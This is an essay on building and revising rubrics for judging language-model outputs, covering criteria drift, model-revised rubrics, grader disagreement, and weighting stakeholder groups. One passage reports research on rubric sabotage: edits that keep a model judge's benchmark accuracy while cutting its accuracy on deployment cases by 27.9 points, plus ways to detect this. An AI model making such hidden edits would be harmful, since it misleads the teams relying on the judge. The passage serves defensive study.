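Grading outputs changes the criteria that people need in order to grade them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

EvalGen has GPT-4 read the developer's prompt and suggest criteria, which the developer can edit or delete. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model judge, while the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these marks. It then reports how many bad outputs the selected checks catch as a set and how many good ones they fail.

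Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers supplied 100 tweets and a prompt for GPT-3.5 to extract up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, but no hashtags. Six participants started from the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria.

Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant saw that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to work out whether the rule against hashtags allowed that. Several participants went back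 to change earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades.

The proper-noun example is a little worrying because the participants relaxed a standard after seeing the model fail to meet it. That is sensible if the original rule was stricter than necessary, but a team could also talk itself into accepting a bad system this way.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study of nine people in short sessions cannot establish that for every task. The participants were also working on somebody else's problem, so they had little reason to think about the criteria beforehand.

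### What later studies found

Other interview studies have found similar changes. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 exchanges with a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. The participants began with criteria from their own knowledge, then added or changed some when the exchanges didn't fit. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine model-written scores for tasks such as screening CVs, and report that the practitioners discovered criteria gradually. Three of the researchers had also worked on EvalGen, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

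People with an established professional standard seem to revise their criteria less. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching drew on dietary science and their training in education to write detailed criteria before seeing any output. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project whose experts made no major structural changes to their criteria after trying the chatbot.

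People may grade the same work differently without having changed their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate several research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times without warning. Agreement between each person's two overall ratings of it was only moderate, at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. An individual's rating would have had to move by more than 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently called a real change. Yet the study found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. Some apparent drift in criteria may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in rating.

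Teams therefore cannot set every criterion before they see outputs, but they can set some. The hospital's pharmacist could have said before reading any summary that it must mention a patient's penicillin allergy.

### A procedure for revising criteria

The hospital could revise its criteria in the following way.

1. **Write down what is already known.** The group drafts criteria from medical knowledge, the law and past incidents, and gives the draft a version number.
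2. **Grade a varied sample.** Two people independently grade each summary on each criterion and give a reason for every failure. They do not know which system or version wrote it.
3. **Revise.** The group records each change, the summary that prompted it and the reason. "The tool often fails this" is not a good enough reason to relax a criterion.
4. **Regrade the earlier summaries.** The graders see them in a new order with the old grades hidden. A few summaries appear twice, to show how much the grades vary when the criteria stay the same.
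5. **Confirm on fresh outputs.** The group freezes the criteria and grades summaries that nobody has used before. Only these results count towards acceptance.

Regrading earlier outputs after a rule change keeps the group from comparing scores based on different standards. Suppose 18 of the first 20 summaries pass. A nurse then finds one that lists eleven allergies and puts a life-threatening one last, after several that cause mild rashes. The group adds a rule that severe reactions must come first, and 14 of the next 20 summaries pass. The pass rate has dropped from 90% to 70%, but only 15 of the first 20 summaries pass when regraded under the new rule, so the tool did about equally well on both batches.

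The fresh sample also helps the group decide when to stop revising the criteria. If the graders read 60 new summaries and find no fault outside their criteria, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that such faults affect fewer than about 5% of summaries. This assumes they would recognise a new fault. If they find one and change the criteria again, they need another fresh sample.

This procedure still fixes the measure in advance, because the group settles on the final version before it sees the results that decide acceptance. Later changes to the system can still reveal new faults. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the list of criteria grew as new errors appeared during a model's training, and came to include criteria against padding answers.

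### Revisions that make a rubric worse

A revision can look like an improvement and still make the measure worse. One easy way to revise a rubric is to ask a language model to review it for gaps. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports about security weaknesses they had planted in simulated cloud systems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it satisfied every check in the rubric.

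With a hand-written rubric, the model judge passed 97% of the correct reports. After a model revised the rubric, the judge passed only 6%, because the model had added requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on fixing each weakness. In another rubric, the model deleted a check for other real weaknesses because it seemed vague. Before the deletion, the judge caught every report that left out a weakness the rubric's author had not anticipated, but afterwards it caught between 8% and 25% of them.

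A poorly chosen test set can hide this damage. One model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 89% on a test set where nine tenths of the reports are flawed, but only 52%, barely better than chance, where half are flawed. A team should therefore measure separately how many good outputs pass and how many bad ones fail.

Asgari and colleagues also calculate what each check contributes. If three checks fail the same report, each gets a third of the credit if the report was flawed, or a third of the blame if it was correct. This equal split is the Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing a joint result among participants. Of 186 checks that models deleted during their reviews, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had helped to fail a correct one. The researchers then accepted a revision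 only if it passed a test based on these credits and did not change the checks that came from human labels. Under this rule, 9 of 10 series of revisions stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting quality on new cases.

Agreement with human labels doesn't show that a rubric works on cases unlike the labeled ones. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls rubric-induced preference drift, a problem that *When Rubrics Backfire* also describes. In the study, a model judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers compared its choices with human preferences on a benchmark, standing for the data a team uses to approve a rubric, and on a target set, standing for the cases the team then uses the judge on. They looked for rubric edits that preserved accuracy on the benchmark but reduced it on the target set.

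In the worst case, the edited rubric raised the judge's accuracy on the benchmark from 68.6% to 70.6% but lowered it on the target by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is only slightly better than guessing. Reading the rubrics would probably not have exposed the problem, since human reviewers in a blind comparison tended to prefer the edited versions. Checking accuracy on a second benchmark didn't help in this case, and accuracy on the target still dropped 25.7 points with a majority vote of three judges.

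The 27.9 points came from a deliberate search for harmful edits, so they reflect sabotage more than ordinary carelessness. When the researchers optimised the rubric for the benchmark alone, the same judge became 2.4 points more accurate on that target but 0.9 to 4.7 points less accurate on the other three. An honest team can therefore lose accuracy without noticing, though probably much less than 27.9 points.

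The most direct way to detect such a shift is to run the old and new rubrics on the same outputs from actual use. If accuracy has fallen by 27.9 points, at least 279 of every 1,000 verdicts must have changed, and a team could see those changes without human labels. People need to judge only the changed cases, because unchanged verdicts cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Small shifts are harder to detect. If an edit changes a tenth of the verdicts and lowers accuracy by 2 points, a team needs about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Ding and colleagues also recommend testing on more kinds of data, checking how sensitive verdicts are to changes in the rubric, and auditing individual cases.

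### Error, ambiguity and different values

Even with a good rubric, two people may grade the same output differently. A statistic such as kappa shows how often they disagree but not why, and the right response depends on the reason.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One grader overlooks an allergy on the second page | Check the evidence and correct the grade |
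| Ambiguity in the criterion | "No other sheet is modified" does not say whether restyling a header counts | Agree on a meaning, add an example and regrade |
| Different values | One grader finds a chatbot's sympathy kind, and another finds it a waste of time | Decide how much each view should count, or report them separately |

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the spreadsheet example, and *MetricMate* gives the chatbot example. To tell whether a disagreement comes from an error, an ambiguous criterion or different goals, a facilitator can first show both graders the relevant evidence. If one of them withdraws their grade, it was an error. If both stand by their grades, each can explain what they think the criterion requires. If they have read it differently and can agree on a clearer wording, the criterion was ambiguous. If they understand each other and still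 disagree, they probably want different things.

The error may also be in the answer key. Hasanbeig and colleagues had systems from three model families attempt the same spreadsheet tasks, and used the differences between the attempts to repair rubrics. AI agents audited 19 repairs and found the reference solution wrong in 11 cases. They judged 11 repairs improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. These numbers may not carry over to new tasks, because the auditors were AI agents and used the same outputs that had prompted the repairs. Still, when several independent attempts contradict the answer key in the same way, that is a good reason to check the key.

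Resolving ambiguity in criteria takes human examples as well as clearer wording. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short examples to the criteria improved agreement between people and model judges, while having a model expand the criteria reduced it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

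Making a criterion clearer may not resolve differences in values. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of chatbot answers kept disagreeing over three rounds, even after the researchers simplified the task. They differed partly in what they considered good enough. Even when all the evaluators gave the same score, they sometimes had different reasons, so a team that discusses only split votes can miss a disagreement.

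Averaging several grades is a good way to reduce random error, but it makes much less sense when people disagree about values. For example, if half the patients rate a chatbot's manner 1 out of 5 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, a rating no patient gave.

### Combining the views of several groups

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two versions of its tool. Doctors give version A 95 points out of 100, and patients give it 60. Doctors give version B 78, and patients give it 76. The choice depends on how the hospital combines these scores.

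| Rule | System A | System B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 77.5 | 77 | A |
| Mean with 40% for doctors and 60% for patients | 74 | 76.8 | B |
| Minimum of 70 from each group | Fails with patients | Passes | B |
| Separate scores | 95 and 60 | 78 and 76 | Left to the decision-maker |

A narrowly beats B on an equal-weight mean because it leads by 17 points among doctors and trails by 16 among patients. If patients spread their scores just 10% more widely, their gap would become 17.6 points and B would win. Equal weighting is therefore less neutral than it looks, since it relies on a point meaning the same to both groups. It also lets high scores from doctors offset the scores of patients who find the system barely acceptable.

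Weighting by role makes sense if one group has more at stake or knows more about the quality being measured. System A wins whenever doctors have more than about 48.5% of the weight, so someone who wanted A could easily find a plausible weight that selects it. The hospital should therefore choose the weights before it sees the scores, then report how far the weights could change without changing the decision.

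Setting a minimum score for each group prevents one group's gain from offsetting another's loss. This rule is useful when the possible harm is serious, such as a summary that endangers patients with scanned records. However, a system that scores 71 with both groups passes, while one that scores 99 and 69 fails, even though a different sample of raters could easily reverse the two-point difference between 71 and 69. A group can also veto every system by demanding a very high minimum. The hospital would need enough ratings from each group to measure its score reliably, and a second rule for choosing among the systems that pass.

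Separate scores show the disagreement most clearly and let other hospitals apply their own priorities, but whoever chooses between A and B will still give each group some weight, perhaps without saying so. The hospital could combine the methods by setting minimums for safety, using a weighted mean for everything else, and publishing each group's scores.

### When different roles rank systems differently

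Changing the weights can change the ranking of real systems as well as invented ones. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models find security flaws in code, using 406 tasks, half with vulnerable code and half with the repaired version. It then scored the results for five roles, each with its own selection of measures and weights. The chief information security officer's profile emphasised finding serious flaws, while the head of engineering's put more weight on speed, cost and avoiding false alarms. The table shows three models from the version of the test that put the code directly in the prompt.

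| Model | Security officer's score | Head of engineering's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 73.3 (1st) | 66.2 (10th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.2 (2nd) | 73.3 (5th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 (11th) | 76.7 (2nd) |

GPT-5.4 seldom called code vulnerable. In access control, one large category, 80% of its warnings were correct, but it found only about one in ten of the flaws. An engineering team would get few false alarms from it, but a real head of engineering probably would not rank a scanner second if it missed nine tenths of such flaws. Halder and colleagues set the weights themselves, using job descriptions, industry frameworks and practitioners' judgement, so the results follow from those weights and do not measure what people in these jobs want. They also ran each test only once and had no cost data for four of the models.

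The security officer's profile also shows how a low weight differs from a minimum requirement. It includes a model's score in its worst category of flaw, but gives that measure only 6 of 80 weight points. Claude Opus 4.6 found none of the authentication flaws, which could lower its overall score by only about 8 points out of 100. A security officer who considered that failure unacceptable would need a rule that rejected the model outright.

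### Letting affected people build the rule

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people affected by an algorithm helped to build its decision rule. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers take donated food to organisations that need it. The algorithm had to recommend which organisation should receive each donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but can leave others with too little.

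Each participating donor, volunteer, recipient organisation and staff member built a computer model of their own priorities. For each donation, these models ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0.

Suppose three models rank organisations X, Y and Z in that order, and two rank them Y, Z, X. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2. Y wins although most models put X first, because no model puts Y last. Since this rule uses only the order of the options, it avoids the problem of comparing one group's points with another's, but it also ignores how strongly anyone prefers one option to the next.

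When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt their models represented their beliefs and considered the combined algorithm fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one organisation, and a test on past donations cannot show how volunteers and recipients would respond to the new rule. Lee and colleagues also found that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs it records.

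### Who should set the weights

No calculation can find the right balance between equity and efficiency, and even people who share a principle often disagree about the metric or threshold that should represent it. Lee and colleagues argue that affected people should help set such trade-offs because they know their own needs and their participation makes the result more legitimate. Lee and colleagues cite a school-timetable algorithm in Boston that was meant to reduce racial disparities. The city dropped it after a public backlash, because its designers had overlooked other things that mattered to the community. Young, a researcher on technology governance, goes further in a Tech Policy Press commentary and wants the most affected communities to direct what developers build.

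It makes sense to give experts and operators a say too, because a patient may not know which drug interactions are dangerous, and the hospital will be responsible if the tool harms someone. But expertise about consequences doesn't determine how much each consequence should matter. A pharmacist can estimate how many patients a missed allergy would injure, but patients have as much right as pharmacists to decide whether preventing one such injury is worth an extra minute of reading for every doctor.

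Asking people for their preferences can also limit what they can say. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that relying on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. Robertson and colleagues interviewed parents and people who helped them enrol their children, and found that the form in which people state their preferences determines how they can take part. A parent who ranks five schools cannot use that ranking to ask for a better school nearby. Similarly, patients who can only weight the hospital's criteria cannot object to the tool itself or add the criterion about calling someone "difficult".

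Whoever chooses the groups, the options and the questions has considerable power, even if the participants set every weight. The hospital could share some of that power by letting patients propose criteria and reject the whole list. It could also give the people at greatest risk, such as the patients with scanned records, a minimum standard that the other groups cannot outvote.
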